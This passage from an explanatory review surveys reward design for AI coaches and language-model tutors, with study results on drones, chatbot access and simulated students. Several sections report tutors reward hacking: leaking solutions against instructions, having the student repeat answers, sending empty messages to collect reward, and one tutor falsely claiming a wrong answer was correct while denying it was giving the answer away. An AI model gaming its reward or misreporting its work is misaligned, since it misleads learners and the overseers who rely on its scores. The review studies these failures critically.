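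The rules also leave out systematic mistakes, such as turning too late at every gate, which real beginners make as well as random ones. Whether a simulated beginner passes a gate or crashes depends on the blended flight, so a beginner whom the expert steers through a gate can improve as quickly as one who does the steering. In the 1968 joystick experiment described earlier, physical guidance had no such benefit six weeks later.

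The simulated learner also has no habit of relying on help. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model this habit mathematically in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. In their model, skill grows with practice and decays when a person delegates work, and the person delegates more when assisted work appears to go better. Skill settles at a single level if the amount of delegation is fixed, but if delegation responds to performance, a person can slide into a low-skill state from which the same tendencies prevent recovery. Help can then raise performance for some time and still leave the person worse off than with no AI. The result is theoretical, but a coach can't learn to avoid this effect if its simulated learners lack it.

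### Paying for changes in skill

Inside the simulator, the program knows the learner's skill exactly. Wang and colleagues use this to replace the Value of Independence with a much cheaper reward, the change in skill at each step:

rₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁

This looks like a reward for improving quickly, but it is also a reward for being skilled. Starting from skill θ₀, the discounted sum of the changes is

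(θ₁ − θ₀) + γ(θ₂ − θ₁) + γ²(θ₃ − θ₂) + …

Each skill level after the first appears twice, once as the end of one change and once as the start of the next. θ₁, for instance, appears as +θ₁ and −γθ₁, which add up to (1 − γ)θ₁. Collecting the terms in the same way for every level gives

−θ₀ + (1 − γ)(θ₁ + γθ₂ + γ²θ₃ + …)

The coach can't affect θ₀, the starting skill, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so any policy that maximises the discounted sum of changes also maximises the discounted sum of skill levels. Suppose γ is 0.9 and skill stays at 0.2 for one step, then rises to 0.5 and remains there. The discounted sum of changes is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The discounted sum of levels is 4.7, and −0.2 + 0.1 × 4.7 is also 0.27.

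The cancellation depends on counting losses as well as gains. (A reward that paid only for gains would pay again each time a learner lost a skill and regained it.)

The last step is to connect skill with independent performance. The Value of Independence depends partly on the physical situation, so a coach could raise it by leaving the drone lined up with the next gate. Wang and colleagues therefore average it over a fixed set of starting situations, such as the start of an unassisted lap, to get v(θ), which depends only on skill. In Proposition 1, they compare two coaches, A and B. Suppose that v(θ) never falls as skill rises, and that learners at every skill level are at least as likely to move up at the next step with A as with B. Then the expected discounted sum of v(θ) is at least as high with A as with B.

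The proof works by showing that A's learners are at least as likely as B's to have reached any given level by any given time. It assumes that both groups start with the same mix of skill, that learners rise one level at a time, and that skill never falls. But the simulator lets skill fall after a success, so the proof covers a simpler case than the one the coach trains on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that allowing skill to fall would require further conditions.

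The proposition also doesn't cover cases where neither coach is better at every level, and in those cases the substitute can rank the wrong one higher. Suppose people can finish a lap alone only if their skill is at least 0.8. One coach brings everybody from 0.5 to 0.7. Another brings half of them to 0.8 and leaves the rest at 0.5. The first coach's learners have the higher average skill, 0.70 against 0.65, but none of them can finish a lap alone.

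Two details of the training make it more short-sighted than the theory suggests. The discount factor is 0.99 at 50 decisions a second, so an improvement ten seconds away counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Each training episode also ends as soon as the learner's skill changes, which in the sum above is equivalent to assuming that the learner stays at the new level forever. If skill rises one level at a time and never fades, these details don't do much harm, because the fastest way to reach the top level is to reach each level as soon as possible. But the coach gets the same reward for a quick gain that fades by the next day as for one that lasts.

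### Learning progress in artificial students

Rewarding improvement is an older idea than Learning to Coach. In *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues trained a program to teach other machine-learning programs. A common reward in such work is −1 for every step until the student reaches a target level of performance, so the teacher gets the most reward by getting the student there quickly. The teacher learns little from this reward because useful and useless steps both receive −1. Lewandowski and colleagues added *learning progress*, the student's performance after the step minus its performance before.

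As with the logic tutor's quiz scores, the undiscounted total reward equals the student's overall improvement. In a lesson of fixed length, a teacher that maximises progress therefore also maximises final performance. If the lesson ends when the student reaches the target, the total is nearly the same whatever the teacher does, so the fastest route is still the best, and the teacher gets more informative feedback along the way.

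In one test, the teacher chose starting positions for a student program learning to cross four connected rooms. In another, it chose goals for a student program learning to control a simulated robot arm. Results were measured by the area under the student's learning curve, which increases with both faster learning and a higher final level. Adding learning progress raised this area from 20.3 to 26.5 in the first test and from 16.5 to 34.6 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant.

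These students were all programs, which makes the reward far easier to obtain. A designer can freeze a program, test it on the target task, and resume teaching without the test having changed it. Testing a person takes up lesson time and, because self-testing helps people learn, also changes what the person knows.

The scale used to measure progress is also a problem, even when the learner is a program. Improving a classifier from 98% to 99% is much harder than improving it from 50% to 51%, yet simple learning progress counts the two gains equally. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic scale instead. Learning to Coach involves the same choice, because the designer's spacing of the levels of θ determines how much the coach earns for each improvement.

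### The drone-racing study

Wang and colleagues compared their trained coach with two others in a test of 33 people, 11 per coach. One of the others was the fading rule from *Cyber Racing Coach*, adapted to drones. The other was a copilot trained to intervene just enough to keep the flight safe and complete the task. All three gave the same spoken instructions and visual cues. Participants steered through 12 gates in a simulator while the program handled thrust and pitch. They flew two laps alone, 15 with their coach over about 40 minutes, and then two more alone.

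The trained coach could no longer look up the learner's skill, so it estimated skill separately at each gate from the time the learner took to reach it. After every three coached laps, the learner flew one lap alone, which gave a cleaner estimate.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fading rule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
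| Minimal-intervention copilot | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The p-values in the table come from comparing each group with itself before training, so they show that people improved but not that one coach was better than another. Direct comparisons of the Learning to Coach group with the other two gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, none of them statistically significant. Wang and colleagues still count their hypothesis of larger average improvements as supported, pointing out that all four comparisons favour their coach and that the groups were small.

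The differences were about 0.6 to 0.76 standard deviations, which would be large for any teaching method. By the formula given earlier for comparing two tutors, reliably detecting a difference of 0.6 takes about 44 people per group, four times as many as the study had. The result is promising and well worth repeating on that scale. (The fading rule may also have been at a disadvantage, since its designers had tuned it for 25 runs in a car.)

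No group practised alone, so the study can't show how much of the 27.9% came from the coach and how much from flying 15 laps. In the race-car study, people who trained without help improved by 25 points out of 100.

Participants took the final test directly after training, on the same track. The study therefore measured unassisted performance, which is a real advance on measuring performance with help, but it did not measure retention or transfer to a new track. Very few studies of this kind include a delayed test. *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes a system that teaches people to walk through doorways with a robot guide dog. The improvement lasted for two weeks, but only five people returned for the delayed test. The system always has people practise the part of the task with the lowest estimated proficiency, and it does not learn a policy for how much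 to help.

### Help where it makes the most difference

Simulating how skill changes requires assumptions that may be wrong. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, avoid this by estimating where a learner has the most room to improve. They define the *learnability* of a situation as

expected return with help − expected return without help

where the return is the total task reward from that situation onwards. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called the range of things a person can do with help but not alone the *zone of proximal development*. A gentle bend that a driver handles well either way has low learnability. So does a corner that defeats the driver even with help. A hairpin that the driver can manage only with help has high learnability.

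The program looks a few steps ahead, considers several routes, and scores each one by

w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

with both weights at 0.5. It steers the learner towards the best-scoring route and reduces its help in situations with high learnability, so that learners can feel the effects of their own actions. This is a planning method, and in the studies with people Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. But the score plays the same part as a reward.

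The gap measures how much help changes performance now. Learning has to be inferred from it, and whether that inference is sound depends on how strong the help is. If a corner is impossible for a beginner, a weak helper can't get them round it, so the gap there is small, as intended. But a strong helper can get nearly anyone round, so the corner furthest beyond the learner's ability may show the largest gap. In the driving studies below, the helper supplied 80% of the control.

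Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard reinforcement-learning test. After 300 attempts, students trained with the method landed more successfully on their own than students who had practised alone or with one of three other kinds of help. The helper's share of control in this experiment was only 10%, because larger shares made the students worse at flying alone without improving their assisted performance.

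The researchers then ran two studies with 30 people each, one on racing and one on parallel parking. In each study, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary blended control and ten alone. The researchers estimated learnability in advance from other novices and kept it fixed throughout the session, so the method did not track each participant's progress.

In racing, everyone drove two laps alone, two practice laps, and two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with blended control. But people who practised alone improved their lap times, as the instructions had asked, significantly more than either group. Compared with them, drivers who used the new method did better on smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving, and had fewer than half as many collisions during practice. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the people practising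 alone concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving.

In parking, the new method produced larger average improvements than either alternative. The statistically strong effects were mainly at a starting angle that people had not faced in their baseline attempts, where they improved more than seven times as much as with blended control. This is encouraging as a small test of transfer, but the ratio means less if the blended-control group hardly improved. Both studies tested people in the same session, and the researchers leave long-term retention to later work.

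An earlier method from some of the same researchers chose what learners should practise by comparing their assisted and unassisted driving. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) found, in a study of 50 people, that this method improved racing times and smoothness more than practising alone did. Two laps of practice may have been too few for the newer method to show such an advantage.

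### When to unlock a chatbot

A program can withhold help for reasons unrelated to building skill. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulate an assistant that is rewarded for each correct decision a user makes. It estimates how the user would do alone and stays silent in familiar situations, because redundant advice makes the user stop listening. In one simulation, the user made 91% of decisions correctly with this assistant, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. But the user's unassisted accuracy in each kind of situation is fixed, so the assistant can't improve the user's skill.

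*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) describes a tutor that is designed to help students learn and controls only when they can use a chatbot. Students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer three multiple-choice questions on each. The tutor tracks wrong answers, time on the task and earlier use of the chatbot. Every five seconds, it can unlock the chatbot for the rest of that text or keep it locked.

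Its reward has five parts, which the researchers wrote by hand from theories of learning:

| Part | What the tutor earns |
|---|---|
| Success | A large bonus when the student completes a task |
| Time | A small penalty at every step |
| Contrast | A bonus for unlocking the chatbot if the student has used it in no earlier task, or withholding it if the student has used it in all of them |
| Struggle | A penalty for unlocking it before any wrong answer, and a bonus for unlocking it after one, which grows with time on the task |
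| Early help | A penalty for unlocking it before a set time, which is larger the earlier it happens |

None of these measures what the student can do later without the chatbot. The reward encourages the tutor to follow a particular theory of good teaching, so the reward's link to learning depends on that theory. Small choices in the formulas also affect the tutor's incentives. For example, the bonus for unlocking the chatbot grows the longer a struggling student has been stuck, so the tutor gains by waiting unless the other parts of the reward outweigh this. Rotter and colleagues adjusted the constants using simulations and a pilot study with seven people. They trained the tutor on simulated students modeled with Bayesian knowledge tracing, with parameters based on another pilot with nine people.

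They then compared the tutor against constant access and no access in a study of 105 university students. After the reading tasks and a drawing activity meant to clear short-term memory, students answered eight scored questions without the chatbot.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score out of 8 | Average number of chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.03 | 11.25 |
| Timed by the tutor | 5.11 | 2.46 |
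| Never | 5.25 | 0 |

The tutor's students scored significantly higher than those with constant access to the chatbot (p = 0.014), and about the same as those with no access. They were also better than the constant-access group at judging which of their answers were right. Rotter and colleagues attribute the benefit to well-timed access, but the tutor also cut chatbot use by almost 80%, and 43% of its students never used the chatbot. A limit of two or three requests at random moments might have worked equally well. The tutor's students made fewer mistakes during practice than those with no access, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different proportions of men and women.

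The results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest, because the statistical tests treated all the students as independent. The students were split across nine sessions, and everyone in a session had the same kind of access, so a difference between sessions could be mistaken for an effect of the tutor. The visit lasted just under an hour on average, so the final questions measured memory over minutes. Several of the tutor's students said that failing first had helped them learn, while one admitted to being tempted to answer wrongly to get the chatbot sooner. Rotter and colleagues have not yet established which parts of the reward matter, and they propose future experiments that remove parts of it.

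## Rewarding tutors that teach by conversation

A tutor that teaches by conversation can write anything, so it has a wider range of actions than a coach that shares the controls of a drone. Designers therefore start with a large language model, which can already hold a conversation and solve many school problems, and use reinforcement learning to change what it writes. General-purpose models need this training because developers have mostly trained them to answer questions, while a tutor often has to withhold the answer.

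Training takes thousands of conversations, far more than most designers could arrange with real students. So a second language model simulates the student, and often a third rates the teaching. The reward depends on these models, so the tutor can learn to exploit weaknesses in either.

### Solving the problem after the conversation

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small tutor (Qwen2.5-7B, with about 7 billion parameters) to teach mathematics problems to another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The student model could solve about a quarter of the problems without help. The two models held eight conversations about each problem, each up to 16 messages long. After each conversation, the student model wrote eight full solutions. The solve rate, r_sol, is the share of these solutions that reached the right answer.

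A third model then read the conversation under two sets of instructions. One asked whether the tutor had given away the answer or the key steps. The other asked about style, such as whether the tutor kept its messages short and let the student do most of the talking. The judge gave two verdicts under each set, and the teaching score, r_ped, was 1 if all four were favourable and 0 otherwise. Leaving out some small terms for formatting, the reward for the whole conversation was

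r = r_sol + λ(r_ped − 1)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. An accepted conversation earns its solve rate, and a rejected one earns its solve rate minus λ.

The training program compares the eight conversations on the same problem. It makes the tutor's messages more likely if their conversation's reward was above the average of the eight, and less likely if it was below. It treats all the messages in a conversation alike, so it reinforces a bad hint along with the good ones if the conversation had an above-average reward. A full training run cost about $400 in computing.

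Suppose the tutor writes out the solution in one conversation. The student model then gets the problem right on all eight attempts, but the judge rejects the conversation. In another conversation, the tutor only asks questions. The student model then gets the problem right on five of eight attempts, and the judge accepts the conversation.

| Penalty weight λ | Reward for leaking | Reward for questioning |
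|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.625 |

Leaking increases the tutor's expected reward whenever it raises the solve rate by more than λ, which here means whenever λ is below 0.375. The break-even point is higher for harder problems. If the student model reaches the right answer through questioning only once in eight attempts, leaking yields more reward at any λ below 0.875, including 0.75. Many of the training problems were about this hard, since the student model had solved most of them less than 10% of the time. A λ above 1 makes leaking reduce the expected reward on every problem, but only if the judge catches every leak. If it misses half of them, a λ of 1.5 has the same average effect as one of 0.75.

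### What the tutors did

After training, a judge from a different model family checked the tutoring on 500 new problems for *answer leakage*, in which the tutor gives the student the solution, openly or in pieces.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
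| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judge's verdict alone | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate of leaks. The tutor wrote out whole solutions, or broke them into fragments that left the student nothing to do but add 2 and 3, although its instructions told it never to reveal the answer. The penalty removed most of this. (The trend was not perfectly smooth. The tutor trained at 1.0 leaked in 18.4% of conversations, more than the one trained at 0.75, so small differences between settings probably mean little.)

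This is reward hacking, and it happens because the program tests the student model on the problem it has just discussed, with the entire conversation in view. If the tutor has written that the answer is 3, the student model can copy the 3 without understanding the problem.

The penalty discourages copying, but the solve rate still measures assisted performance, because the student model can see the tutor's hints during its test. This applies even to the 21.2-point rise at λ = 1.5. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of transfer, which they leave to future work.

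The judge can also miss faults in the teaching. The researchers present one conversation with the tutor trained at λ = 0.75 as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone pressed the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and got 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the right answer was 81², or 6,561. The tutor led the student model to 81, wrongly said that this was the correct answer, claimed that it wasn't giving the answer away, and then asked for the answer. When the student model replied 81, the tutor congratulated it on working this out alone. Neither set of judging instructions asks the judge to check the mathematics, so the solve rate was the only protection against wrong teaching.

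### Hiding the tutor's words

Two of the same researchers tried to fix the test. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) test the student model on a new problem that needs the same method. For example, after a conversation about the prime factors of 85,085, it has to add up the prime factors of 34,034. They also replace every tutor message with "(hidden)", so the student model can see only its own side of the conversation.

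The reward is the normalised gain described earlier, estimated from 16 attempts before the conversation and 16 after. If the score falls, the reward is the plain difference between the two scores instead, because normalising can produce very large negative values when the starting score was high. A judge also checks that everything the tutor said was true and that the tutor did not give away the solution. If the conversation fails either check, the reward is −0.2, however much the student model improved.

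Using a new problem and hiding the tutor's words might be enough to stop leaking, even without the checks. To test this, the researchers trained versions of a small tutor with parts of the design removed.

| Version of the tutor | Gain on the new problem | Conversations in which it handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | +0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two checks | +0.23 | 61% |
| Trained with a test on the same problem | +0.23 | 47% |

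The gains are practically the same, but the tutor trained without the checks handed over the solution about twice as often (61% versus 31%). Under the new test, telling no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, because the student model improved by about the same amount whether it had worked out the method or copied it into its own messages. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Each version came from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

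During development, the tutors also found ways around the new test. Sometimes they told the student model the answer and asked it to repeat it, so that the answer remained in the student's own words. Other times they sent messages with no content and collected the reward for whatever the student model worked out unaided. The judge's final instructions rule out both.

These numbers depend heavily on how a leak is defined. Macina and colleagues count it as a leak if the tutor names the key method before the student has tried anything, even in the form of a question. By that definition, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model leaked the solution in 93% of conversations, compared with 29% in the earlier work. The tutor's instructions also differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a designer should not compare leak rates across papers.

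After training, the largest tutor no longer asked students to work independently. It asked them to justify something in 22% of its moves, up from 9%, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. Independent work takes time and mostly helps with later problems, and every training conversation covered just one problem. The reward included an unassisted test on a new problem, but the test came too soon for independent work to be worth the time. Asking students to work independently is the conversational equivalent of gradually withdrawing help, which worked best in the race-car study described earlier.

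### Rewarding the next reply

A designer can also score each message as the tutor writes it. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, use one model to predict the probability y that the student's next reply will be correct. Another model, GPT-4o, rates the tutor's message for accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and so on, which gives a score r between 0 and 1. The two make up a mixed reward:

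score = w × y + (1 − w) × r

The researchers set w to 0.5. At each point in a conversation, they collected several possible messages and, for any two whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring one.

A student might overlook the word "twice" in a problem. The tutor could ask what 6 × 4 is, which has a 95% chance of a correct reply and a teaching score of 0.4, or what "twice" means in this problem, which has a 50% chance and a teaching score of 0.9. At w = 0.5, the messages score 0.675 and 0.70, which is too close for the program to learn from the pair. At w = 0.8, they score 0.84 and 0.58, so the tutor learns to ask for simple multiplication. Easy questions are the obvious way to raise the first part of the score, and only GPT-4o's rating discourages them.

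Training raised the predicted rate of correct replies to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o as a tutor and 45% for the human tutors in the dataset. The trained tutor's average teaching score was 9.37 out of 10, about the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. But the same model made the predictions in training and in the test, so the tutor may partly have learned what that model overrates. The model ranks a correct reply above an incorrect one about 76% of the time, so it makes more than enough errors for this to happen. GPT-4o also gave the human tutors a lower average score (6.97) than an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters (7.20). The human tutors were crowd workers and may not have been very good, but the rating may also favour the way language models write.

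### Rewarding a judge's verdict

Some designers drop the student's results from the reward and rely on the judge, which makes the choice of criteria critical. In medicine, for example, a tutor who questions trainees about a patient can spoil the lesson by naming the diagnosis too early. The tutor can also do real damage by responding to a dangerous mistake with another gentle question when the trainees need a correction. A penalty for revealing answers discourages the first failure but makes the second more likely.

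In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to guide a group of simulated trainees through a case on simulated ward rounds. A judge scores each response on its structure, its analysis of the trainees and its clinical safety. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these scores, but failing any of three critical criteria replaces the sum with a large penalty, so skilful questioning can't make up for unsafe advice. Early in training, 8–12% of responses received this penalty, mainly for serious safety failures or badly formed output, and the rate later settled below 2%. The fall is encouraging, but it could also partly reflect the tutor learning to make mistakes that the judge overlooks.

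*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a mathematics tutor on eight criteria: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, manageable explanations, good questions, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. A conversation that stops before the teaching is complete gets zero on all eight. Without this rule, a tutor could earn points for being warm and not giving away the answer while teaching very little.

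When they first trained on these criteria, the average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6, but the conversations grew from about 7 rounds to 17. A longer conversation gives the tutor more opportunities to ask good questions and be supportive, and nothing in the criteria discouraged it from continuing. So the researchers added a penalty for length, designed so that it could never outweigh a clear difference in quality. They first round each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A score of 0.7 stands for the range from 0.6 to 0.8, and the penalty applies only to the part above 0.6:

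reward = 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98^(extra turns)

The extra turns are those beyond the shortest complete conversation on the same problem. Ten extra turns lower the reward from 0.70 to 0.68. The reward stays above 0.6 however long the conversation gets, while a conversation in the next range down can earn at most 0.5. Adding the penalty cut the average length from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and slightly raised the average score, but the score for good questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

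These scores come from the judge that supplied the reward. PEARL scored 13.3 points higher than the untrained model with that judge and 15.1 points higher with a separate judge, which suggests that the tutor had not merely learned the first judge's quirks. However, the first judge was trained on ratings by Gemini 3 Pro, and the second was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may well share those quirks.

Comparisons with teachers are more informative. On 300 pairs of conversations, PEARL's judge agreed with experienced teachers about which was better 82% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the conversations differed widely in quality and 69% when they were close. The 69% figure probably matters most for training, because the program compares conversations by one tutor about one problem, and many of them will be close in quality. A judge that is wrong on 31% of close pairs can still provide a useful signal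 if its errors are random. But if it consistently rates longer explanations higher, for example, training will make the tutor's explanations longer.

The same comparison also casts doubt on a scoring model from the MathTutorBench benchmark, which both Dinucu-Jianu's team and Macina's used to check their tutors. The model agreed with the teachers on 51% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The test was hard for the model because it scores single messages, while the teachers compared whole conversations. Still, high scores from it are weak evidence of good teaching over a whole conversation.

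### How realistic are simulated students?

All of this assumes that the simulated student responds to teaching roughly as a person would. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, checked this against about 1,900 real online conversations between tutors and middle-school students. They gave each simulator a conversation up to a certain point and compared its next reply with the real student's. One simulator was GPT-4.1 with instructions adapted from Dinucu-Jianu's.

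| Simulator | Same kind of reply as the student | Same error, when the student made one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the adapted instructions | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the student actually behaved | 51% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on real students' replies | 68% | 5% |

Of the prompting methods, the adapted instructions did worst overall. Prompted models tended to give correct answers, ask for information and write in polished sentences, while real students often just wrote "yes". Training on real replies improved the style and type of the simulator's replies, but it still almost never made the student's actual mistake. Even GPT-4.1, given a summary that revealed how the student had behaved, reproduced the mistake only one time in five.

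The errors simulated students make matter because a tutor trained on those students practices responding to those errors. It may have had little training on a real child's mistake, such as adding two fractions by adding their numerators and their denominators.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because the same student might have made a different mistake on another day. No simulator could therefore score 100%, and nobody knows the highest possible score. GPT-4.1 is also much better at math than the Llama model that played the student for Dinucu-Jianu and Macina. Llama's mistakes are real, since it gets most of the problems wrong. Macina and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is better than having a model fake mistakes. But as they acknowledge, a language model's failures on hard algebra needn't resemble a child's misconceptions.

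It is easier for a simulator to sound like a student than to make the mistakes a student would make. When Chang and colleagues showed experts a real reply and a simulated one, the experts identified the real reply only 62% of the time with PEARL's simulator, and 63% and 65% of the time with two older simulators. A designer who relied on this test would conclude that all three simulators were fairly realistic.

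The simulated students are also unusually cooperative. Dinucu-Jianu instructs the student model that collaborating with the teacher is in its interest, but a real student may just press for the answer.

### Training a simulator on real students

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each student. They first trained a small language model on many students' records, then continued training it on one student's records. They did this for 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. They scored the simulators on *fidelity*, which is how well a simulator reproduces the student's own answers, and *responsiveness*, which is how often it reaches the correct answer after receiving a tutor's guidance.

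| | Fidelity: StudentSim / GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim / GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.71 |

In chess, the simulator predicted a particular player's next move more than half the time, compared with 45% for a specialised model of human play. Its advantage in mathematics was much smaller.

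Beyond some point, a higher responsiveness score makes a simulator a worse source of reward, because a simulator that learns too easily rewards a mediocre explanation almost as much as a good one. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, and a chess engine or an answer key supplied the correct answer. The records don't show how the real students would have responded to that guidance. A score of 0.91 therefore describes only the simulated players, who nearly always found the right move after the tutor's explanation. Real players would surely miss some of these moves, particularly when the tutor only asks questions. Yang and colleagues note that the simulator has not yet been compared with real students under the same guidance.

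They then used the chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor received a position and a player's bad move, and wrote advice. The simulator received the advice and chose again, and the tutor's reward depended on how much the new move improved on the old one, as measured by the chess engine Stockfish. On its own, this would reward a tutor for naming the best move, so the researchers multiplied it by two other scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one for describing the board correctly. This simulator was trained on all the players together, so the individual simulators' fidelity scores don't apply directly to it.

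Eight competitive chess players compared the advice with that of two other tutors, without knowing which was which.

| Tutor | Responses with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the simulated player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the simulated player | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

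Yang and colleagues reasonably attribute the differences to the reward, but the more realistic simulated student may not explain all of them. Only the StudentSim tutor had the extra scores for accuracy and style, and the largest improvements were in accuracy and in fit to a student who likes being taught by questions. The quality of guidance, which neither extra score targets as directly, improved much less. Isolating the simulator's effect would require adding equivalent scores to the GPT-5.4 version or removing them from the StudentSim version.

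### Students with no tomorrow

None of these rewards looks further ahead than the end of a conversation.

| Work | What teaching can change in the simulated student | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | The text it can see | The same problem, straight afterwards |
| Macina and colleagues | Its own earlier messages | A similar problem, straight afterwards |
| Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025 | The predicted chance of a correct reply | The next reply and a rating of the message |
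| He and colleagues | The text it can see | A rating of the tutor's response |
| Chang and colleagues | An estimate of each skill, updated every turn | A rating of one conversation |
| Yang and colleagues | Its revised answer | The revised answer and two ratings |

A designer can't fix this by waiting a month before the test. When a language model with fixed parameters plays the student, teaching changes only the text in its context. The model will do as well in a month as it does today if that text is still there, and no better than before the lesson if it has been removed. Such a student doesn't gradually forget, relearn or benefit from spacing, so a tutor trained on it can't learn the value of spaced review. The designer would have to add a model of memory, like the half-lives in the vocabulary tutor described earlier, and the reward would then depend on whether that memory model was right.

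Even simulating a single long session is difficult. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates students in a physics game and a virtual pharmacy, where a session can involve more than a hundred actions. A model that chooses one action at a time tends to drift away from the type of student it should imitate. Having the model plan a stretch of behaviour before carrying it out reduces the drift. The simulated sessions came closer to those of real students but covered less of their variety when data were scarce. Nobody has yet trained a tutor on these simulated students, and the student profiles describe what students do during a session but don't cover what they remember later.

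### Trials with people

None of the six tutoring projects in the table measured whether people learned more from the trained tutor, but four asked people for their opinions. Scarlatos and colleagues report that their 2025 tutor's messages were of high quality, based on people's evaluations of some of them. Two hundred medical students tried ClinTutor-R1 and gave it the highest average rating of the models compared. Teachers who read PEARL's conversations with simulated students preferred it to its untrained version in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL. The chess players rated StudentSim's written advice.

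Teachers and expert players can spot errors and bad explanations, so their opinions are useful. The medical students' ratings are harder to interpret, because students at the Air Force Academy gave better evaluations to professors whose students did worse later.

The closest thing to a proper test is the trial with Dutch high-school students described earlier, in which a trained router chose the teaching instructions for a language model. The router's advantage in simulation disappeared with real students, even on the score it was trained to raise. But it only chose from ready-made sets of instructions, and retraining the tutor itself may have larger effects.

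## When learners pursue a different goal

Simulated students cooperate with a tutor because their designers program them to, but real learners have their own goals. A teenager with six problems due tomorrow may mainly want to finish them, and an employee on a compulsory course may want the certificate. Both can reach their goals by influencing the measures that determine the tutor's reward. For example, a correct answer brings the teenager closer to finishing and increases the tutor's reward, whether or not the teenager understood it.

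*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) introduced the term *gaming the system* for getting correct answers and moving ahead by exploiting patterns in the software's feedback and help, instead of thinking about the material. Gaming differs from cheating in that the learner breaks no rule. In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report of the behaviour to 1973, when students took computer lessons by teletype.

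A learner who games a fixed program mainly harms themselves. A tutor that learns from experience will also repeat whatever it was doing when it was rewarded, so one group's shortcuts can change how it teaches everyone.

### How learners get credit without learning

Many tutors offer a sequence of hints that ends with the answer. A learner can click through to the last hint and copy the answer. If the reward counts correct answers or finished problems, the tutor quickly earns full credit for this, so it learns to offer hints early and to prefer problems whose hints reveal the most.

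A designer can limit the damage by counting only correct first attempts as evidence of knowledge. Cognitive Tutors, which about 5% of American middle and high schools had adopted for mathematics by 2004, work this way. But Baker and colleagues point out that these tutors eventually run out of problems and repeat old ones, and that teachers sometimes move students on to keep them from falling too far behind. A patient student can therefore still advance without learning the material.

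Systematic guessing works wherever the program lets a learner keep trying. On a question with four options, someone who clicks them in order finds the right one after 2.5 clicks on average, which takes a few seconds. If the tutor is rewarded for eventual success or short problem times, it earns a high reward on multiple-choice questions even when the learner is only guessing, so it learns to set more of them.

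Learners can keep asking a chatbot for the solution. This corrupts rewards for satisfaction, staying in the conversation and a correct next reply, because the tutor can earn them by giving the answer. Suppose learners who get the answer on their third request rate the tutor well, while those who don't get it leave. The tutor learns to give the answer on the third request, and learners find out that they only need to ask three times.

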